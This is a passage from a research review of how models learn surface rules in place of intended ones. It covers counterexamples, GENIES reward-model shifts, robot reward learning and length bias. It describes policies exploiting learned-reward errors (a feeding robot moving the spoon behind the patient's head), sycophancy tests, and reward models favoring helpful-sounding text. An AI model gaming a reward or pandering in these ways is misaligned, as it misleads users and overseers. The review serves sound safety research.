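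Surface-only counterexamples are often much easier to produce. If a model assumes that two sentences with the same words have the same meaning, a simple template can generate pairs such as "man bites dog" and "dog bites man". A human usually has to write pairs that share a meaning but few words. Developers may therefore collect mostly surface-only counterexamples, which remove the surface rule without teaching the intended one.

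### Newer language models

All these language-model thresholds come from models released by 2020, and the evidence on newer models is less systematic. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied Tülu 3, an openly published language model that adds "I hope it is correct" to answers to two-part math problems. The researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different numbers of answers with the phrase and answers with it removed. Models that never saw the phrase during fine-tuning never used it, so the habit had not come from pretraining. In the other models, the frequency of the phrase changed with the mixture.

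The model appears to have learned a probability of using the phrase instead of a rule about when to use it. That is a reasonable way to fit the data if nothing in a problem determines whether the answer contains the phrase. Counterexamples may reduce an unwanted habit like this one gradually, and it may persist as long as some training examples still contain it.

In the 2026 contests between text features, adding a third kind of passage consistently failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, which fits Lovering and colleagues' finding. These results give a limit on feature strength but not the number of counterexamples needed.

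### Repair after training

Developers may not discover that a model has learned a surface rule until after training. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few counterexamples could then repair the model. They first trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object, then continued training with a small patch in the corner of every automobile image. Afterward, adding the patch to pictures of other objects changed the classifier's prediction 33.5 percent of the time, up from 1.2 percent before the training with patches.

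The researchers then trained the classifier on 10, 50 or 200 counterexamples, along with a much larger sample of other training images. About half of the counterexamples were other objects with the patch, and the rest were automobiles without it. A control used the same images but left the patch off the other objects. The table shows how often the patch still changed a prediction afterward.

| Additional images | With the patch on other objects | Without the patch |
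|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

Some of the improvement came from further training alone, since the control also reduced reliance on the patch. But more images helped only when they included the patch on other objects. With 50 images, accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3 to 80.5 percent. Even 200 images did not return the classifier to its original 1.2 percent. The advantage over the control at 50 images appeared in all five seeds, though that is a small sample.

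Zhang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in a simulated scientific search. After 332 observations, a statistical model ranked region A above region B, although B was better. Ten accurate observations from random locations did not correct the ranking in any of 19 runs. One observation near B corrected it in 13 runs, and five corrected it in all 19. The model was a Gaussian process, which updates its predictions by Bayes' theorem, so it is closer to the ideal learner than a neural network is. In both experiments, the researchers knew in advance which error to correct, whereas a developer who does not know the surface rule can't choose counterexamples this precisely.

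### Number, share, variety and timing

Most experiments can't separate the number of counterexamples from their share of the training data. In MSGS and in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, counterexamples replaced part of a training set of fixed size, so number and share rose together. Jha and colleagues say they can't tell whether their turning point depended on reaching 2,000 counterexamples or 1 percent of the data. The same question arises in reinforcement learning when designers randomize a coin's position in some of the training levels.

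The best evidence that the share of counterexamples matters comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who discarded images of the common combinations and kept the rare ones. A large model trained on less than 5 percent of the data then did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Giving the rare images extra weight had not achieved this. The ambiguous examples, which the ideal learner ignores, did harm here. Sagawa and colleagues' memorization explanation can account for this, because removing common examples makes the surface rule's exceptions a larger share of what the model has to fit.

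There is also good evidence that the choice of counterexamples matters. Jha and colleagues' networks needed both kinds of counterexample, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, relevant examples worked far better than an equal number of random ones. Researchers have studied variety within one kind less directly. Qin and colleagues found that models needed enough distinct center-embedded sentences to settle on the hierarchical rule, but those sentences were ambiguous training data, not counterexamples.

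The effect of timing is the least clear. Zhang and colleagues showed that late counterexamples can work, but did not compare them with the same counterexamples shown earlier. Early counterexamples might prevent a model from adopting the surface rule at all, while late ones might have a stronger immediate effect because a model that already follows the surface rule makes large errors on them. A direct test would give two groups of models the same counterexamples and the same amount of training, and vary only when the counterexamples appear.

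## Reward models trained to judge instruction-following

Developers can add counterexamples only when they know which response is right. A person can check whether a grocery list makes a healthy meal, but may be unable to check a plan for a large research program. Developers could train a reward model on responses that people can judge, then use it to score responses that people can't.

People's labels fit more than one rule. In ordinary examples, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the one that a helpful, agreeable person would write, so a reward model could fit the labels by recognizing how such a person writes. It would then give the wrong scores when the most helpful-sounding response did not follow the instruction. On tasks that people can't check, nobody would notice, and a system trained on the scores would learn to produce text that only sounds helpful. Held-out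 examples don't protect against this, because people can label them only for tasks they can check.

### Testing by analogy

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for indirect evidence. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another kind for which they had correct labels. If a reward model trained on simple math questions can also judge university-level ones, that is some reason to trust it on even harder questions. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before flying the aircraft.

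The study uses 69 pairs of training and test sets, called distribution shifts. In an extreme shift, the test set looks very different from the training set but does not target any particular wrong rule. The two sets may differ in required skill, question difficulty, response quality or language. Other extreme shifts move from familiar tasks to invented ones, or from answering math questions to writing them for an exam.

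A probing shift targets a specific unwanted rule. Some test for human-like traits, such as sycophancy (pandering to the user's opinions), common misconceptions and typical reasoning errors. Others test for cues such as length. Only the probing shifts are disambiguating tests, because a model that recognizes the writing of competent people could judge answers about both Python and history without checking whether they follow the instruction.

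The reward models were versions of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Clymer and colleagues replaced the last layer with a new one that gives each response a score r. The probability that response A is better than response B is then

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The researchers fine-tuned most of the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters, on about 650 examples at a time. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the data sets. A student checked samples from seven of the data sets and agreed with 94 percent of the labels on average.

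### Measuring what training elicits

To control for a lack of ability, such as knowing little Spanish, the researchers estimated each model's capability on a test by training it on examples of the test task itself. As a baseline, they measured how often the original language model assigned a higher probability to the better response. They call this baseline the zero-shot policy because it needs no training examples.

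Let S be the accuracy on the test after training on the other task, T the estimated capability, and Z the accuracy of the zero-shot policy. Then

elicitation = S / T,

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

One model was trained on math problems and then judged responses to instructions that mentioned a reward for disobeying. Its accuracy S was 45.6 percent, slightly below the baseline Z of 48.3 percent, and T was 91.9 percent. Elicitation was therefore 45.6 / 91.9, or about 50 percent, and differential elicitation was (45.6 − 48.3) / 91.9, or about −3 percent.

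Clymer and colleagues describe elicitation as the share of examples a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. This makes low values sound better than they are, because each example has only two responses. Guessing would be right half the time and give an elicitation of 54 percent in this case.

### Offers of money and changes of length

In a simplified version of one test item, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capital letters, but the prompt also includes an offer of $100 for an answer in capitals. A reward model that learned the intended rule, to favor answers that follow the instructions, would score "dog" higher. One that learned to favor whatever a person would plausibly write might score "DOG" higher, since a person might well take the money. Ordinary instructions contain no such offers, so ordinary training data fit both rules.

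After training on general instructions and exam questions, LLaMA-30B, the largest model in the study, often preferred the disobedient response. However, the published scores imply that its accuracy on this test was almost exactly 50 percent, so it did not consistently choose either to follow the instruction or to take the money.

The evidence that the same model followed a surface rule is clearer on science questions where the instruction asked for a wrong answer. The scores imply an accuracy of about 10 percent, far below chance, which means the model preferred the correct answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. The rule "prefer the correct answer" fits nearly all ordinary training data, because few people ask for mistakes.

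In the length test, the better response was always shorter in training and longer in the test. LoRA training gave a differential elicitation of 0 percent, while a random direction in the model's activations, which amounts to guessing, gave 52 percent. If capability was close to 100 percent, as it was on most tests, the trained model must have been wrong on nearly every pair. The score of zero also means that the zero-shot policy was wrong just as often. The test therefore shows that the model did not follow instructions, but not whether it preferred short responses or probable ones.

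The researchers also replaced a few training examples with examples from the test task. For most of the shifts they tried, replacing as few as 6 of the 650 examples changed the results completely. In the length test, the model still chose wrongly even when the longer response was the better one in 10 percent of its training examples. Its training loss had fallen almost to zero, so it may have memorized those examples as exceptions, as the image classifiers in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments did. The rapid improvement on other shifts also needs some caution, because in the sycophancy data the correct answers always went with particular prompts, and a handful of examples could have taught the model that cue.

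### Good results on the extreme shifts

Elicitation averaged 85 percent on the extreme shifts but only 53 percent on the probing shifts, close to the result of guessing. Among the extreme shifts, training on Python problems gave 87 percent elicitation on US history questions, training on easy visual pattern puzzles gave 75 percent on hard ones, and training on ordinary Python gave 96 percent on problems in an altered version of the language.

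The model trained on code did well on history, but the same model was right on only 59 percent of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the science questions that asked for wrong answers, it was right 42 percent of the time. Its success on history is therefore poor evidence that it had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

Not every model failed every probing test. On one sycophancy test, a model trained on the visual puzzles was right 94 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent, inferred from its scores, for the model trained on general instructions. Perhaps puzzles about shapes give a model little chance to learn to be agreeable, but the experiment did not test this.

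### The perplexity explanation

The trained models tended to succeed and fail on the same tests as the zero-shot policy. That policy chooses the response with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a response made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁, …, tₙ, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Text that resembles the pretraining data generally has low perplexity.

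Across the shifts, the trained models' accuracy correlated at 0.7 with that of the low-perplexity policy, which chooses the response with lower perplexity. LLaMA-30B agreed with the policy on 70 percent of test examples but chose the correct response on only 66 percent, so it predicted which response had lower perplexity better than which was correct. If the two had made unrelated errors, they would have agreed on at most 66 percent of examples, however accurate the policy was.

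This was unexpected. Text written by a language model naturally has low perplexity, but these reward models started with a random final layer, so swapping the labels for good and bad responses would have reversed everything they learned. Differences in capability don't explain the pattern either, since they had almost no correlation with test accuracy.

One of two explanations Clymer and colleagues considered is that the models learned a surface rule of preferring low-perplexity responses, meaning those that are easier to predict. Correct answers are often easier to predict because there are fewer ways to be right than wrong. In the training data for the extreme shifts, the low-perplexity response was the better one 78 percent of the time. About a fifth of the labels contradicted the perplexity rule, so the data distinguished it from judging instruction-following. But Hermann and Lampinen's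 networks also relied on an easy feature when a harder one was more accurate.

If the models had learned to prefer low-perplexity responses, they should have relied on this rule more when it fit their training data better. The researchers checked whether the low-perplexity policy's accuracy on the training data predicted how many test errors it shared with the trained model. The correlation was only 0.2. They also trained models on data in which the low-perplexity response was usually the worse one. Those models should have learned to prefer high perplexity and done badly wherever the low-perplexity policy did well, but there was no visible relationship in either direction. This is evidence against the first explanation, but it is not decisive, because many of these training sets were narrow and had other easy cues, such as the same words recurring in every good response.

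The second explanation is that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model, so fine-tuning picks them up more readily. A reward model might learn to recognize a helpful or agreeable person, and its choices would match low perplexity only because such people are common in the text. This explanation fits the results largely because it predicts so little. Nobody measured how salient each feature was before training or changed the pretraining text, and the researchers call their evidence for this explanation weak.

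### Later evidence on perplexity and salience

Perplexity only partly predicts what newer models prefer. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that three language models checking solutions to math problems more often called a solution wrong if it had high perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge model's preference, which account for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. The judge also favored some languages over others when perplexity was equal.

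There is now better evidence that pretraining influences reward models even though their final layer is new. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

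The gap narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome, and even then a similar gap involving a third model family, Qwen, persisted. The models in GENIES trained on a few hundred examples, so a strong influence from pretraining would not be surprising. But Christian and colleagues studied preferences among values, not instruction-following. Their result also fits both explanations, because the inherited preferences matched the word probabilities.

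Two other studies are relevant to salience, though neither used reward models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels data without human help by searching for labels that are consistent and that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. The method did no better than chance when the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because the pretrained model had no basis for linking the sun to a poem's quality.

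*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels or labels only for an easy task. One data set contained public statements that could be true or false and lean left or right. When the prompt asked about factual accuracy, nearly every method still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning. In a separate test on math solutions, the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

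These results show that naming the intended feature in the prompt may not be enough. They are a weaker test of salience, because Canavan and colleagues inferred which features were salient from the same results that salience was supposed to explain. A convincing test would measure salience first and then use it to predict the outcome. Researchers have since done this with feature strength, including for a set of reward models.

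### Attempts to elicit the intended rule

Clymer and colleagues also asked whether a different training method would lead a reward model to the intended rule. To test this, they chose 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had done badly.

The most successful method, mass mean shift, leaves the language model unchanged. It records the activations of the model's attention heads for good and bad responses in the training data, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. Given a new pair of responses, it checks whether the difference between their activations points the same way. It uses only the 48 attention heads that best separate good responses from bad ones in training. Linear artificial tomography works similarly but uses the activations of whole layers.

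Contrast-consistent search uses no labels. It makes two versions of the question of whether a response followed the instruction, one with "yes" added and one with "no", then looks for a direction along which they get opposite values. Contrastive representation arithmetic also uses paired answers, but it uses labels and averaging as mass mean shift does.

The table gives the mean differential elicitation for LLaMA-30B.

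| Method | 15 selected shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| Linear artificial tomography, better of two prompts | 9% | 1% | 13% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 9% | 3% | 10% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4% | −20% | 16% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Prompt-tuning (training only an added prompt) | −1% | −6% | 9% |
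| Random direction | −1% | −24% | 8% |

A method that reached the model's full capability on all 15 shifts would have scored about 48 percent, so the best method closed only a quarter of the gap. On 6 of the 15 shifts, mass mean shift was about as accurate as guessing or worse.

Mass mean shift's advantage over LoRA is also less impressive than the averages suggest. More than half of the advantage came from the length test, where it scored 63 percent and LoRA scored 0. Guessing would have scored 52 percent there, so most of the gain came from no longer being consistently wrong. Contrast-consistent search benefited in the same way. It had the highest score on the probing shifts, although it was right only 53 percent of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on the same task. The selection of shifts also put LoRA at a disadvantage, because the researchers included a shift only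 if ordinary fine-tuning had failed on it. On the extreme shifts, LoRA and mass mean shift tied.

Accuracy on test examples from the same task as the training examples would still have been a poor way to choose the best method. By that measure, LoRA was right 94 percent of the time and mass mean shift 86 percent.

### Model size and the limits of the tests

Smaller models helped predict which shifts a larger model would do poorly on. Across all 69 shifts, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B after LoRA training correlated at 0.74 with that of a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 with that of a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter model. A developer could therefore use a smaller model to find many of the failures with less compute. But the largest model was only ten times the size of the smallest, and models whose accuracy is highly correlated across shifts can still differ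 in how accurate they are. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts, but average accuracy on the probing shifts did not improve with size. Larger models also shared more of their errors with the low-perplexity policy, whereas the researchers expected them to share fewer if greater size helped a model stop using perplexity as a cue.

Measuring capability by training a model on the test task may teach it a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. LLaMA-7B reached 99 percent accuracy on hard puzzles about ordering materials by density, so the researchers suspected that it had learned a special procedure for them. High capability on a test also doesn't show that the model has any general concept of following instructions, so some of the failures may reflect the lack of that concept rather than a preference for another rule.

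People can judge all of the tasks, so a reward model could pass every test by imitating human judgment, which would not help with tasks beyond human ability. The reward models also only compared finished responses, so the tests did not cover what happens when another model trains on their scores. That model can find and exploit rare errors that hardly affect average accuracy.

### Tests of newer reward models

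Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether newer reward models take the instruction into account. For each task, they collected four responses in different styles and wrote four prompts, each of which suited only one response. In one example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suited a request for precise legal wording, while a chatty one suited a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always gave its highest score to the same response, whatever the prompt, would be right 25 percent of the time. The best of 24 models clearly used the prompt, but it was right only 49 percent of the time.

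Reward models also have difficulty with precise constraints. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a section of prompts with added requirements, such as answering without the letter *u*. Only one of the four responses to each prompt meets the requirement, and a program can check which. The highest-ranked reward model overall chose that response 66 percent of the time. It scored 97 percent on safety and 98 percent on recognizing responses that stay on topic. Several other leading models scored about 40 percent on the constraints, closer to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

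*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for models to score well by recognizing good style. All the responses to an instruction came from the same language model, and one response counted as better than another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. People checked the labels. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The best dedicated reward model averaged 0.13, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model prompted to compare responses, averaged 0.51. Developers may therefore get better judgments of instruction-following from a strong general model than from a specialized reward model.

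These failures are harder to explain than those in GENIES, where the researchers knew and controlled the fine-tuning data. Newer reward models learn from large mixtures of comparisons, and a low score could come from ambiguous labels, wrong labels or a lack of skill. But some of these models' habits look like surface rules. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

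Requests for wrong answers have also become a standard test for models that write responses. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small language models the same question with different instructions, such as to answer correctly, answer incorrectly or double the correct result. It recommends reporting the ability to do a task separately from the ability to follow instructions about it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests a range of unusual requests, including some for deliberate mistakes, and points out that fine-tuning data rarely include requests for mistakes. Without such requests, the data fit the rule "answer correctly" just as well as the rule "follow the instruction".

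## Rewards inferred from human preferences

Errors in a reward model matter most when another system trains on its scores, because that training can lead the system into situations that the reward model's training comparisons never covered. Robotics researchers have studied this problem in simulated control tasks, where they know the true reward and can check the learned one against it. In these studies, the reward model trains on comparisons between trajectories, which are recorded attempts at a task.

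### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The formula that Clymer and colleagues used for pairs of responses is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it also applies to trajectories. If r(A) is the total reward for trajectory A, the probability that a person prefers B to A is

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The predicted probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If the first option's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

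For an example with written answers, suppose that the reward depends on an answer's number of correct points and its length in hundreds of words, with weights p and q:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, 300 words | 2 points, 200 words | p + q |
| 4 points, 400 words | 2 points, 200 words | 2(p + q) |
| 5 points, 500 words | 2 points, 200 words | 3(p + q) |

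The probabilities of these choices depend only on the sum of the weights. The three choices therefore have the same combined probability, 61 percent, under a reward that counts only correct points (p = 1, q = 0), one that counts only length (p = 0, q = 1), and one that penalizes length (p = 2, q = −1). But these rewards give a 200-word answer with three correct points a 73, 27 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being preferred to a 300-word answer with two. More comparisons like those in the table would not distinguish between the rewards. A standard penalty on large weights would make p and q equal, but the comparisons themselves give no reason to prefer equal weights.

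### Accurate reward models that produce poor behavior

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers started with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that did each task well, and mixed in random actions at different rates to get attempts of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label every pair among 324 attempts, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained one policy on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

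| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the much better policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimization does not explain the failures. In Feeding, for example, the two policies scored 277 and 124 on the learned reward, but −27 and 129 on the true reward.

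The Reacher arm folded up and spun quickly. In Feeding, the reward model learned to use the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller difference also meant a smaller distance. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Success in Feeding rose from 5.7 percent with 780 comparisons to 60.3 percent with the full set. The same increase in comparisons raised success only from 4 to 10 percent in Reacher and from 0 to 1.3 percent in Itch Scratching.

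Tien and colleagues studied nuisance features, which have no effect on the true reward, by removing them from the reward model's input. In Reacher, these included the joints' angles and speeds, and removing more of them produced a better policy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also improved slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the nuisance features, but not enough to stop the reward model from using them. Removing nuisance features did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

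Noise in the choices also made the policies much worse. The researchers simulated people who sometimes chose the worse trajectory, gave less weight to early steps, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high and sometimes exceeded the accuracy without noise. Simulated people who chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities mislabeled fewer than 3 percent of pairs, but the resulting policies were far worse. Some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

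A reward model can also lack information that affects people's choices. In one Feeding experiment, the researchers hid what happened to the food. The policy trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model had all the relevant features. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning rather than control of the robot. However, results on this task vary considerably between set-ups, since the rate corresponding to 97.3 percent was 60.3 percent in the main experiment.

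Itch Scratching remained difficult even with accurate choices, all the relevant features and no nuisance features. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a feature indicating whether the robot had scratched the spot. The reward model could have computed this from contact, movement and force, but simpler features were easier to use, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

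### Why optimization makes the ambiguity worse

Candidate rewards may agree on both the training and the held-out comparisons, but a policy trained on one of them moves toward whatever that reward scores highly, including states the others would score low. In the earlier example, a policy trained on the length-only reward could produce 5,000 words with no correct points. That answer scores 50 under the length-only reward and 0 under the points-only reward, although the two rewards agreed on every training comparison.

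A small error in a learned reward can have a large effect. In Reacher, joint speed correlated only slightly with reward in the recorded attempts, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Fast spinning produced speeds far above those in the recordings, so even this small weight resulted in a large reward.

Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned rewards and the true reward, where 0 means they are equivalent. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training trajectories (0.210 compared with 0.233), but farther from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 compared with 0.598).

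Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, the best policy under this penalty gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, an extra reward of 1 makes an answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the alternatives. A stronger penalty limits the change, but it does not help determine which candidate reward is right.

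Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty in which a second network estimated how unfamiliar the policy's states were. Performance got worse because the policy exploited errors in that network too. They also collected new comparisons from the policy's trajectories and retrained the reward model over 50 rounds. Performance remained poor, even though these comparisons should supply counterexamples where the policy goes wrong.

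When several rewards fit the same preference comparisons, the problem differs from a designer writing the wrong reward. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, the designer has to change the formula, because the robot can earn a high reward by dropping rubbish and picking it up again. In the noise-free experiments by Tien and colleagues, every label agreed with the true reward, but other rewards also fit all the comparisons. Choosing among them requires information that distinguishes them. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn a different goal from it and not behave as intended.

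### Asking for more informative comparisons

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) call the problem reward confusion. They used six small grid worlds to study the offline case, in which people compare only existing trajectories. In three of these worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent stopped at its goal, so a reward model could learn to reward calm water. In the other three, a position or color usually identifies the goal during training. For example, most keys are yellow in training but can be any color at test time.

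One remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), first estimates which trajectory would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. A person then compares that trajectory with a few from a ranked list to find its place. Placing a trajectory in a list of 15 takes at most four comparisons and shows how it ranks against all 15.

In a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with the standard method to 17.7 with IMPEC, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. The standard method averaged less mainly because it learned the wrong reward in some runs. IMPEC made little difference when the agent had to fetch a key or go to a particular door. Chen and colleagues ran five seeds per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise, which is plausible because one wrong answer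 can misplace a trajectory and produce many wrong comparisons.

People could also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method that trains on each preference and a stated reason for it, and reports much less confusion than with comparisons alone. In the earlier example, the reason "this answer has more correct points" would distinguish between two rewards that both fit the choices.

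### Length bias in language models

Length became the standard example of a surface feature that influences reward models for language. By 2023, researchers had shown that these models often favor longer answers even when those answers are no more helpful, according to the literature review in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026). Developers responded by penalizing length in training or by building reward models that score length and quality separately.

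People's choices explain only part of reward models' biases toward features such as lists and jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. People chose a response with a list over one without 65.5 percent of the time, and a response with jargon over one without 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers also rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time. Across five features, including length, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

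Reward models can also favor shorter answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer math solutions lower scores. Its method, which separates the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, made the average score nearly constant across lengths.

More data may not remove a surface feature either. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze direct preference optimization (DPO) for a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features. They assume that training changes the scores only slightly. Let c be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in the intended feature, and s its lead in the surface feature. With one feature of each kind, their result implies that the weight training adds to the surface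 feature is proportional to

E[c²]·E[s] − E[cs]·E[c],

where E is the average over all comparisons. This is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly, however many comparisons there are.

Under this approximation, training pushes every preferred response toward the same lead in score. Suppose the preferred response leads by 1 in quality in half the pairs and by 3 in the other half, but always leads by 1 in length. Either feature alone would identify the preferred response in every pair, but training adds weight only to length, because its lead is always the same. The approximation gets less accurate the more training changes the scores.

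### Comparing three training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) compared DPO with two other training methods to test whether the choice of method matters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses individual responses labeled good or bad, with a loss inspired by research on how people weigh gains and losses.

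The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10 or 90 percent of the examples had an artificial pattern. This table gives average accuracy at 10 percent and then at 90 percent for six of the nine patterns.

| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: good solutions contain a particular word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
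| Math: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: the good response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a passage: the answer is in the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
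| Instructions: good responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

DPO and KTO did better than SFT in math, while SFT usually did better on questions about a passage. But these gaps already existed when only 10 percent of the examples had the pattern, so they are weak evidence about resistance to surface features. The change in performance as that share rose from 10 to 90 percent is more informative, and it was smallest for DPO.

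DPO's stability may partly reflect its training settings, since SFT used three passes through the data instead of one and a learning rate almost seven times as high. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of which rule a model learned, because a model that adds an unnecessary date to every answer has learned the surface pattern but can still answer correctly.

### Counterfactual pairs and ties

Another approach is to change the comparisons by using counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that ideally differ in only one feature. Researchers can use these pairs to measure a bias, or add them to the training data as counterexamples.

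*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took existing comparisons, kept the preferred response as the better one, and rewrote the rejected response to include more of an unwanted feature, such as jargon. After training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 32.5 percent of cases, down from 39.4 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Overall scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

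The increases came from overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. The new pairs always put the unwanted feature in the worse response, so the models learned to penalize it rather than ignore it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that doesn't require a list of the surface features. Crome uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite an answer so that it is better or worse in one of them. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward.

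Crome raised the average RewardBench score of one 9-billion-parameter model from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. Safety improved from 77.5 to 87.1 percent and reasoning from 85.9 to 94.4 percent, while ordinary chat stayed at about 98 percent. On difficult chat questions, some versions of Crome did worse than an earlier method that also added artificial comparisons. Rewording or irrelevant text still caused many errors. Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8 percent on altered inputs, compared with 21.5 percent for the earlier method.

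Moya and colleagues use ties in DPO, labeling one of two equally good responses as preferred at random. If m is the preferred response's lead in score, the average loss over both possible labels is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

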